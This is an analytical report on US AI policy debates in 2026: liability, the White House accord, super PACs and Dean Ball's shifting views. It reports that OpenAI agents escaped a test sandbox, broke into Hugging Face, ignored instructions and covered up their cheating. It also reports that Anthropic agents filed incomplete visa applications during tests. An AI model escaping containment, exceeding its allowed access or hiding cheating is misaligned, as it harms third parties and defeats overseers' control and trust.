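Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute treated the escapes as a cybersecurity problem. In *Containment Failure* (2026), he blamed the "panic response" on descriptions that make language models sound too much like people. The security researcher Dan Guido, quoted in AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, called the break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The law professor Kate Klonick was also more worried about the industry than about its models. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she concluded that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

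In thezvi's view, the security failures were real but secondary, because a model fails when it tries to attack what it should know is a real target, whether or not the attack succeeds.

Both explanations fit the facts. A better sandbox, the sealed environment in which a lab tests a model, would have stopped OpenAI's agents. But labs need strong sandboxes because models may try to get out, and a sandbox that contains today's model may not contain one that is better at hacking. People also can't supervise agents closely. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to follow in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Dalton's reading still leaves open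 how a lab will contain the next model.

Other light-touch advocates wanted to leave the matter to existing law, and comments by Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, supported their case. Asked in September about the "meaningful penalties" he had called for, he said the legal system for cyberattacks already worked well and mostly needed enforcing and adapting. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), published by the conservative opinion site Townhall, used his answer to argue against a "regulatory empire" built on speculative fears. Delangue was the victim, which gives his view some weight, but heavy rules could also hurt his business, which depends on open models.

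People who wanted to be much harder on the companies also disliked talk of "rogue" AI. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argued that such language could thwart investigations by drawing attention away from how the company designed its tests and what its managers decided. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the break-in. Dalton objected to the language because he thought it caused panic, whereas Nguyen and her colleagues thought it let OpenAI off too lightly.

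Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee, wanted AI developers to face the same product-liability rules as other manufacturers, which put him at odds with much of his party. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the October panel that ordinary negligence law was a starting point. Under that law, a victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model," he said. "They're coming for your company." The panel expected harder cases when a user directs an agent to do wrong, or when several people have modified an open model.

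Liability works for an accident like the one in July, because Hugging Face knows who attacked it and OpenAI can afford to pay. For catastrophes that would cost more than a company could pay, the panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance for nuclear accidents.

### The calls to slow down and the reply from Sacks

The leading labs asked for more than liability. In the second week of September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, including testing standards, independent audits and incident reports. AI Central reports that OpenAI also dropped its opposition to four California bills, two of which Governor Newsom signed. This was a large change for the company, which had opposed SB 1047, although it had always said it preferred federal rules. That same week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that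 the labs were gambling with people's lives.

Dario Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slower development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace between companies, and seeking international cooperation. He immediately committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

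AI Central made the familiar objection that such rules favour large labs, and added that none of the proposed remedies dealt with sandboxes, which were what had failed. The second claim seems too strong, because an evaluator working inside a lab could inspect its sandboxes. But it is fair to ask OpenAI and Anthropic why they needed a federal law before securing their own tests.

David Sacks answered the call for a slower pace with "go ahead" in a 13 September post, which The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces. He reasoned that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier, so they could slow it themselves. He thought they had selfish reasons to do so, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims and customers prefer predictable models. If they refused to slow down without new regulation, he wrote,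 "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

If a company slowed down on its own, that would be good evidence of sincerity, but refusing would not prove bad faith, because a company that believes in the danger may also believe that a less careful rival will take its place. Sacks accepts that reasoning about countries, as his warning to CBS News about China shows. He could answer that he was inviting only two companies to slow down, not the whole country, but those two had most of America's lead.

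The companies also had a legal reason to want the government involved, because competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of this kind, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Sacks expected product liability lawsuits to discipline model developers, which conflicts with what other investors had wanted. Midha of a16z, for instance, had wanted to free developers from liability, which would remove the threat of those lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe had already chosen product liability, with strict rules due to start on 9 December 2026. Europe adopted those rules alongside the AI Act, so lawmakers can combine product liability with direct regulation.

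Trump rejected stronger guardrails and said the industry already had enough regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. In the same report, Sacks challenged Amodei to either explain how Anthropic could make advanced AI safe or let someone else run the company. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said. Taken literally, that standard is stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on frontier models, but Sacks wanted the developer to apply it to itself.

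### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks later Trump brought the companies to the White House and signed a one-page agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his new name for AI, which he ordered agencies to use from the same day. (Crowell & Moring cites a poll in which 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% the new term.) The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promised four things:

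1. **Internal controls** that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into other systems.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls independently.
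4. **A committee of independent board members** that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

"Alignment" here means that a model behaves as its developer intends. Its inclusion in the accord was a change, because neither the Action Plan's list of dangers nor the tests under the June order had included loss of control. The accord covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped, and aims to prevent unwanted actions by the model itself. The administration had changed which risks it considered but still relied on voluntary measures.

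Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied at the next day's hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. The accord gives no one the power to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. None of the four promises requires a company to publish the results. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended without signing, as did Amazon's founder, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

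The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they disagreed about how soon. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Sacks could support the accord without changing his position, since he had argued all along that safety was the companies' job.

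### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, a former a16z managing partner who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

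The task force has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". If those advisers are the president's science and technology council, Sacks will co-chair the study and Marc Andreessen will be in the group that writes it.

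New laws and rules did not come up at that meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. The leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and Michael began work on a system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks.

Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October, saying of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the task force was considering making incident reports compulsory. As an example, Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

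Mandatory incident reporting would be a notable step for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting rules. Light-touch advocates would also find it easier to accept than those rules, because a company reporting an incident describes something that has already happened and doesn't have to estimate what a model might do. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had all chosen some form of incident reporting. Thierer and Neil Chilson might still object, as they did in 2024, that officials cannot keep such information safe.

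On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they agreed, according to the White House:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for internal controls, including controls on unexpected access to other systems | 31 December 2026 |
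| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the minimum standards, which the companies set for themselves. If the companies meet all four dates, Clayton will have some evidence about voluntary controls before his own deadline, but little time to see whether they work.

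### Two networks of super PACs

While the companies were making promises to Trump, people on both sides of the argument were spending heavily on the 3 November congressional elections. They used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

a16z and Greg Brockman launched the first network, Leading the Future, in August 2025. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reports that it said it had $100 million from the industry, and that it copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that rewards friendly candidates in both parties and spends against hostile ones. Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money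 on elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Brockman, $25 million in 2026 | Amodei, $1 million; other AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

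The spending and results come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit shortly after the vote. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports the gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz. It also cites a tracker that put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the sum of the two figures in the table. The tracker may count different kinds of spending, so the totals are only approximate.

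The networks' largest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The victory led some donors to stop funding Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

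### Safe seats and nervous voters

Winning 41 of 48 races does not show that a group changed any result, since it could match that record by backing 41 certain winners and seven certain losers. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Fairshake's record shows how much the choice of races matters. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, according to White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

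Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election. It put between $4 million and $5 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican in a strongly Republican state, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulation.

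Public First could point to new members of Congress with a record on AI, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law. Their elections are better evidence of influence on future bills than a count of wins, although they do not show that either man needed the money to win.

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Neither result measures concern about catastrophe, because voters may oppose data centres over electricity prices or noise and fear AI because of jobs. Townhall, which opposes new regulation, cites polls that come closer to measuring that concern, in which more than half of Americans wanted a pause and over 80% wanted stronger safeguards. Catastrophic risk did come up in parts of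 the campaign. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, spoke in his victory speech of technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of extinction.

Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending. He may be right about new laws, but a group that wants to block legislation has an easier task, because it only has to stop a bill in one chamber or persuade a president to veto it.

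After the vote, Brad Carson of Public First claimed a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and that anyone serious about regulation and "frontier lab safety" should build a broad coalition. He did not name any safety measure that his group would support. His remark about 60 votes could be an offer to negotiate or a reminder that 41 senators can block a bill.

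## How far each actor moved

Dean Ball moved further than any other well-known light-touch advocate. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked Congress for mandatory audits in 2026, and has explained at length what changed his mind. Most of the others left only scattered remarks, which the table lists by date. If an entry gives only a preferred policy measure, no matching statement about risk was found. A blank cell means that nothing was found, though the person may well have said something.

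| Who | 2023–24 | 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Andreessen, June 2023: AI cannot decide to kill anyone; misuse is real; existing law is enough | Submission to the White House: fears are "speculative"; punish harmful uses | Roadmap, probably by April: hacking, CBRN and evading control deserve federal tests; developers disclose a few basic facts |
| Sacks | | October–November: fear is a capture strategy; federal rules, not state ones | June–September: cyber danger is real, with little evidence of imminent catastrophe; short voluntary tests, and companies handle safety |
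| Thierer | June 2023: gives no odds on extinction; autonomous weapons could be catastrophic; some advance rules for them, voluntary audits | Submission: voluntary standards, with Congress leading on safety | June: official vetting is no longer voluntary and lacks clear rules |
| Chilson | March 2024: AI raises security concerns, such as rivalry with China; no compulsory reporting | March: models pose no inherent risk until someone applies them; a standards office inside NIST | May–June: voluntary tests only, under Commerce and not the intelligence agencies |
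| Ball | 2024: unsure what the catastrophic risks are; opposes SB 1047 | September: misuse is real, rogue AI unlikely; supports SB 53 and private auditors | May: the danger to national security is immediate; mandatory audits. October: incidents will get worse |
| Cato or Mercatus | Huddleston of Cato, March 2024: a light-touch approach, with Congress in charge | | |
| Ng | 2023–24: cannot see how humanity would go extinct; regulate applications, not models | | After the June order: welcomes it |
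| LeCun | October 2023: extinction warnings help companies capture regulation; protect open source | | |
| Verdon | 2024: "doomers" are wrong; keep AI decentralised | | |

### Ball on SB 1047 and SB 53

Ball began writing about SB 1047 the day after its text appeared, under the title "California's effort to strangle AI". In September 2025 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that amendments had steadily reduced his opposition to the bill. By the end, he said, he saw a plausible case for it but remained "moderately opposed". He was less confident than its supporters about what the catastrophic risks were, thought its liability provisions were premature, and disliked using training compute to decide which models the bill covered.

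About a month after the August amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Ball used it a little and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was close. He later thought he had been slightly too optimistic about its training method. He also credits conversations with the people behind SB 1047 for changing his views, and says some of them shifted for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities.

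By 2025 he supported SB 53. The bill had dropped the duty of reasonable care, which resolved much of his objection about liability, but it kept a compute threshold, in his words, "despite my best efforts". He also changed his mind about the risks, which he had doubted, and came to think that dangerous abilities were close enough to justify a rule.

Supporting SB 53 was still a smaller step than supporting SB 1047 would have been, because SB 53 mainly required disclosure. o1-preview came out before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but Ball doesn't say he should have supported the bill in response. He thought the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented.

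### When he thinks governments should act early

Ball told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that a democratic government should mostly react to problems, because early rules can lock a country into a bad arrangement. Nobody knew, for example, how future models would learn new skills on the job. They might do it by processing far more text at once, which would require few new rules, or by changing their own weights as they work, which would create "a whole different set of risks". Ball would bet his own money on his predictions, but he did not think 60% or 70% confidence was enough to impose policies on everyone else.

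Ball makes an exception for problems that people already understand well. For example, quantum computers should be able to break today's encryption, so the US government has already set standards for encryption that can resist them. He thinks biosecurity and cybersecurity pose similar problems, though less clearly defined ones.

Thierer's exception requires the harm to be immediate, but Ball wanted the government to prepare for the threat to encryption even though it was not immediate.

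Wiblin objected that a government that waits may start regulating too late, and that early rules leave time to correct mistakes. Ball's exception addresses this objection for weapons and hacking, but barely for loss of control, where uncertainty about how future models will work is greatest.

### The proposal with Buchanan

Ball spent five months in the White House in 2025 as the main staff writer of the Action Plan. He later said on The Cognitive Revolution episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he had written it both for Washington officials at the time and for the same officials a little later, once they took powerful AI more seriously. He hoped they would reread it and see more in it. The plan is therefore a poor guide to how worried Ball was. He also said he had expected models with "scary cyber capabilities" by late 2025 or early 2026, so Mythos arrived roughly when he expected.

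His interest in auditors predates the plan. Before entering government, he worked with Fathom, a nonprofit that wants private organisations to check AI developers under government licence. He described American bank supervision to 80,000 Hours as the model. When a bank supervisor sees a practice that breaks no rule but could become a serious problem, it can send the bank a "matter requiring attention" and return in six months to see what has changed. Several private bodies, chartered and occasionally audited by the government, would supervise AI labs in the same way.

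Ball preferred this to a central regulator because he expected interest groups to take the regulator over. Teachers' unions or therapists, for instance, might use an office meant for catastrophic risk to protect jobs in their professions. He was still only 65% to 70% happy with the academic proposal behind the idea, and said he did not generally endorse legislation.

He had also argued, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses, which avoids the compute threshold he disliked. In January 2026, he and more than two dozen others published *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security.

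On 4 May 2026 the *New York Times* published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (2026) by Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. They wrote that AI "poses immediate risks to national security" and that Washington lacked urgency. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), their two main requests were tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits. They wrote that Congress should require the audits and that "independent expert bodies overseen by the government" should carry them out.

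Ball had opposed SB 1047, which also required annual independent audits, so he had now taken a different position on a similar proposal. But the two proposals differ in ways that mattered to him. In 2024 he doubted that a California agency could reliably accredit auditors of frontier models, and he saw that more as a federal job. SB 1047 also had requirements other than audits.

### Objections to the audits

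The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* argued against the audits on regulatory-capture grounds, saying that the largest labs could afford them but start-ups could not. It called the threats "entirely hypothetical" and noted that Buchanan advises Anthropic, which his article with Ball had disclosed.

But by then Britain's AI Security Institute had watched Mythos take over a simulated company network. The point about start-ups depends on whom the law covers, and Ball had argued for covering only large developers. The Dossier was more persuasive on staffing: most people who can evaluate a frontier model work at the labs or at organisations the labs fund. Ball's *Biography* lists advisory work for two groups in the auditing field, METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and mandatory audits could bring such groups more work or influence.

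AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises private verification because developers would pay the people who judge them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer who misjudges a risk loses its own money. This gives insurers a stronger incentive to judge risks accurately than auditors get from protecting their reputations, at least for losses the insurer can afford.

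In June Ball added detail to the design in an essay. According to the summary in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he wanted government-certified auditors to check each lab against its own published safety framework. Unless the auditors may also judge whether the framework is good enough, a lab could pass by promising very little, which is also a weakness of SB 53.

### What Ball still rejects

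OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he could not think clearly about the labs as new centres of power without working inside one, and that he would keep his independent public voice. The audits he supports would cover OpenAI. He supported them before he joined the company, but he made his later statements as its employee.

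Ball still opposes giving officials control over releases. He described the White House's intervention on Mythos as "informal, highly improvised" licensing, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. He also objected to the classified tests in Trump's June order, and not only because of the secret threshold. He thinks a society works out how to handle a new technology through the separate judgements of millions of people, and that decisions by a few officials about models the public has never heard of will be brittle. He said he would make that criticism under any president.

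In a debate with Max Tegmark hosted by Liron Shapira, Ball argued against requiring AI to be approved the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He doubted that any leading lab would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. He may be right, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so withholding a release would not have prevented it. Ball's work at OpenAI partly concerns risks from unreleased models, since he expects labs to make the most important decisions about models they are still using internally.

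He also opposes pauses and bans, though in June he was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission declare that it would not treat a narrow agreement between labs to slow down as a cartel. His support for open models has weakened too. He entered the field partly to defend them, because he feared that a few companies would gain too much power. By June 2026 he called himself a "spiritual supporter" who found the economics and the national-security realities "pretty rough".

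His view of extinction has changed least. In *2023*, a March 2026 essay subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", he accused many people in AI safety of being vague about what a superintelligence could do and assuming it could do almost anything. A reply in the comments on another of his essays that year, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, is evidently his and gives more specific reasons:

- Researchers have made more progress on alignment than many of them expected ten years ago.
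- Knowledge is scattered, and companies will stop an AI agent from sharing their data with competitors, so no single system will know everything.
- More intelligence helps a great deal with practical problems, but not without limit.

Ball then makes an exception in his reply for biology, where an AI might plausibly design a weapon that could wipe out humanity. His scepticism about existential risk is therefore mostly about loss of control.

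Ball had given 80,000 Hours another reason to doubt that AI would turn on people. He said the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, so an AI seeking power would probably do so by creating economic value. But businesses trade because force is expensive and because they need customers and workers, so the argument is weaker for an AI that needs neither. Ball also admitted that a world with well-aligned AI would be hard to tell apart from one in which misaligned AI was making everyone richer. If so, AI's good behaviour so far is weak evidence of the progress on alignment that he later cited.

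In October Ball told an audience at Harvard that he expected AI incidents to "worsen in severity, scale, and speed", and that much of frontier AI governance would be "built in a state of crisis". Wiblin had warned him of this a year earlier. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball spent most of the lecture attacking the belief that machines will inevitably replace people in running companies and governments. He pointed out that AI had cost far fewer jobs than people who hold this belief would once have predicted. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

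### Other statements from late 2026

Pro-technology writers outside Washington's AI debate also took up the question after the summer's incidents. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of technological catastrophe. They think p(doom), the probability a person gives to an AI disaster, adds little. They doubt that AI is close to consciousness or to acting on its own motives, and they saw little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition.

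Andreessen started from nearly the same premise in 2023 and concluded that AI could not decide to kill anyone. The Breakthrough writers conclude that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage", and that both developers and governments must account for the risk. They expect the useful remedies to be familiar and limited in scope. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but little is required to make their argument. The July agents ignored instructions and covered up their cheating, and a lab has to contain that behaviour whatever the agents' inner lives are like.

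Sacks and R Street's Mark Dalton kept their positions after the summer's incidents. In May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Dossier called the threats hypothetical, so that claim does not show how its writer would judge the later evidence.

Andreessen's current view is harder to establish. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, written after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, bases its account of Andreessen's position on his 2023 manifesto. We found no statements on catastrophic risk by Cato, Mercatus, LeCun or Verdon from the second half of 2026.

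### Four patterns of movement

Ball is the only advocate whose beliefs clearly changed. In 2024 he said he was unsure about the catastrophic risks. In 2025 he said he had changed his mind, and named the model that had helped to change it. He had changed his mind about how soon AI would have dangerous abilities, but he still did not expect AI to turn on humanity.

The best example of an actor widening the scope of risks it addressed is a16z. Its roadmap proposed tests for loss of control, a danger Andreessen had ruled out in 2023. This is weaker evidence than a statement from Andreessen would be, because the firm's policy staff may disagree with him.

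Representative Jay Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium and later sponsored the FRONTIER Act. He changed which policy he backed, but nothing he said shows that his view of the danger had changed. Sacks is a borderline case, because he helped stop a 90-day review and then accepted a 30-day one. If his objection was always to delay, he did not change his position.

**Chilson and Thierer applied consistent views to a new proposal.** Chilson opposed compulsory reporting in 2024 and compulsory testing in 2026, and in both 2025 and 2026 he wanted the government's testing office under the Commerce Department. Thierer was asking Congress to set the rules in 2024 and was still complaining about unclear rules in 2026. Neither man's recent statements show whether he has become more worried about catastrophe.

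Ng probably belongs in the same group as Chilson and Thierer. He had argued that the law should regulate applications, not models, yet he welcomed the June order, which provides for testing models. Because the tests are voluntary, he could support them without giving up that position.

LeCun and Verdon cannot be classified because their statements stop in 2023 and 2024. Cato and Mercatus cannot be classified either. Ball was a Mercatus fellow when he attacked SB 1047, but he had left by the time he called for audits, so his change of mind doesn't show whether either institution changed its position.

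## What drove the changes

Light-touch advocates had several reasons to change their positions, and many of these reasons emerged within about a year of each other. Press reports, scholars and the advocates themselves offer six main explanations, which lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When people should move | Who should move | What they should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence of dangerous abilities | Soon after a model or incident reveals them | People who said they were waiting for evidence | Measures against the danger revealed |
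| The need to offer something for preemption | After preemption fails without an offer, and as state laws spread | Members of Congress and companies that want one national rule | Federal duties, but not the same duties from states |
| China and the security agencies | When a rival catches up | Officials in security posts | Government tests that delay nobody |
| Commercial interest | When the alternative costs more than the rule | Companies and investors | Cheap or voluntary measures, without liability |
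| Public opinion and elections | Shortly before or after a vote | Elected officials and donors | Whatever answers voters' main worries |
| Changes of personnel | When someone leaves or arrives | Institutions, not individuals | Whatever the newcomers already wanted |

Because advocates can change their positions for several of these reasons at once, evidence that conflicts with an explanation is more informative than evidence that fits it, which shows only that the explanation is possible.

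### Evidence of dangerous abilities

Two people have said publicly that an AI model changed their views. Dean Ball named o1-preview, and Representative Lori Trahan, who was never a light-touch advocate, named Mythos. Such accounts need corroboration because people like to credit evidence when they change their minds. Ball's conduct matches his account. He later supported SB 53, a state law, even though doing so did nothing to bring preemption closer.

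The White House's change is harder to attribute to Mythos, because the Action Plan's tests came before it. Earlier models may have prompted them, since Ball drafted the plan after o1-preview had changed his expectations. The talks on stronger oversight may also predate Mythos. Trump called off the May signing only six weeks after the Mythos announcement, and by then a White House team had been negotiating for months, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*.

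Mythos explains the step to pre-release access much better. Officials were discussing a formal review within a month, and the June order covered only hacking, the ability Mythos had just demonstrated. It left out the other dangers listed in the plan. If officials had simply become more afraid of AI, they would have had no reason to narrow the list. The September accord followed a similar pattern. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the companies promised controls to keep their models out of other people's systems.

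Trump had just cancelled the signing, and in an article of 29 May Lee concluded from this that the administration's preference for permissive policy had outweighed the evidence. Trump signed a similar order four days later. But Lee was partly right, since the review still shrank from 90 days to 30. No comparable new evidence appeared between the two dates, so lobbying is the more likely cause of the shorter review.

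*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) casts doubt on the appeal to evidence by comparing recent calls for more proof before regulation with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which denied risks to delay action. It adds that AI companies have close ties to many of the researchers who produce the evidence. If the demand for evidence were only a tactic, those making it would raise the standard each time someone met it. David Sacks came close to doing this when he said in June 2026 that he was open to evidence but saw very little of an imminent catastrophe. But breaking into a simulated network is far from a catastrophe, and Sacks did accept voluntary tests. The tobacco comparison also fits Mythos badly, because a company published alarming evidence about its own product and a British government laboratory confirmed part of it.

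Someone can also support testing before there is any such evidence. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulation for now while they build the ability to test models, gather information and write rules quickly. They expect this to cost taxpayers money but burden companies very little. They argue that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Someone who accepts this argument could have backed the plan's tests in 2025 while thinking disaster was unlikely.

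### The price of preemption

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) found that for earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, Congress rarely overrode state laws without a federal replacement. It also cites a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Representative Jay Obernolte therefore had a legal reason, as well as a political one, to add federal duties to his proposal.

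In their account, federal action is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule. In the early 1960s, California issued the first American limits on car emissions. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that no other state needed to copy. They asked for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits. In 1967 Congress agreed to override the states, but let California alone apply for a waiver.

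AI policy followed a similar course. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought conflicting state laws on model development were plausible but had not yet appeared. By the following summer, California, New York and Illinois all had frontier AI laws, and Obernolte was sponsoring a bill to impose federal duties. a16z probably wrote its roadmap between those dates. The coalition that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe had also begun to form. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

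Bargaining over preemption does not explain the Action Plan's tests, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its testing duties in June 2025, before the Senate rejected the moratorium. Bargaining doesn't explain the June 2026 order either, since a president cannot cancel state laws and so could not offer preemption in exchange.

### The same duties from a state and from Congress

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is how one actor responds to similar requirements proposed by a state and by Congress. If it opposes the state requirements but supports the federal ones, that suggests its position depends on jurisdiction or bargaining rather than its view of the risk, since the danger is the same in both cases.

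Utah's HB 286 and the federal FRONTIER Act both covered developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and both required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast notes that the federal bill would have barred states from imposing the main duties in Utah's bill.

| Who | Response to state duties | Response to federal duties | Likeliest objection |
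|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte | Backed a moratorium that would have blocked them | Sponsored them | State authority |
| White House | Called Utah's bill "unfixable" | Sceptical of strict duties in the June draft | Binding duties at either level |
| a16z | Opposed the safety plans in SB 53 | Offered five basic facts about each model | Duties that go beyond basic facts |
| Thierer and Chilson | Opposed SB 1047 | Opposed reporting under Biden's order | Compulsory rules made in advance, or their legal basis |
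| CCIA | Asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law | Wants a national standard, but did not join the groups Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act | Unclear |

Only Obernolte clearly opposed the duties at the state level but supported them at the federal level. He is therefore the best evidence for bargaining as an explanation, but it doesn't fit most of the others, who disliked the duties at either level.

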